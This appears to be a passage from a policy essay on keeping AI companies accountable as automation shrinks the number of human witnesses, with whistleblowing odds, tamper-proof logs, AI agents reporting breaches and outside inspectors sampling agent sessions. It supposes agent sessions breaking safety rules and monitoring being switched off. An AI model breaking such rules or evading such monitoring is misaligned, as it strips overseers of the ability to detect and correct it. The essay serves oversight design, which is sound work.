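Suppose 40 people would once have noticed the gap, and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report was about 87%. If automation leaves only four people who would notice, that chance falls to about 19%. Each of the four would also be easier to identify, so they would probably be less willing to speak. If each one's chance of reporting fell to 2%, the chance of at least one report would be about 8%, even if the company had not weakened its whistleblowing policy.

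**Guaranteed access to records.** Staff could ask for a contractual right to see the results of safety tests, breaches that monitoring detects and every change to the safeguards. The company should send these records to everyone in a large group each week, so that opening them would not single anybody out. By contrast, Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted risk reports in July. Wider access raises the risk of theft, but the company could leave out training methods and anything that would help an attacker.

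The company could still decide not to record something embarrassing. To prevent this, its systems could log changes automatically and send an outside body a copy that managers can't edit. A company with tens of thousands of AI agents at work, as at Anthropic, would also produce more records than people could read, so staff would need software to search them.

**Reports from AI agents.** A company could instruct its AI agents to report any breach they notice. The agents would see much more than the remaining staff, but the company trains the agents and chooses who receives their reports. It could also turn off the reporting, as the managers in the example turned off monitoring. Also sending the reports to an outside body would help if somebody there had time to separate real problems from mistakes.

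Finding problems is an outside inspector's job, so she doesn't have to risk her career or hide her identity to report one. She can also check a large amount of automated work by sampling it. If one agent session in 100 broke a safety rule, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If one in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3%. These odds assume that she recognises every violation in the sample and that the company can't choose which sessions she gets.

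Inspectors could protect the remaining human witnesses too. If they met every member of the monitoring team privately once a month, a meeting would not reveal who had complained. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could start now, but the companies can end those arrangements. An inspector with a legal right of entry would be harder to remove, but SB 53 doesn't create such a right.

Inspectors would still benefit from tips. If they sampled agent sessions from June, they would miss the gap in May, but a single employee could tell them which three weeks to check.
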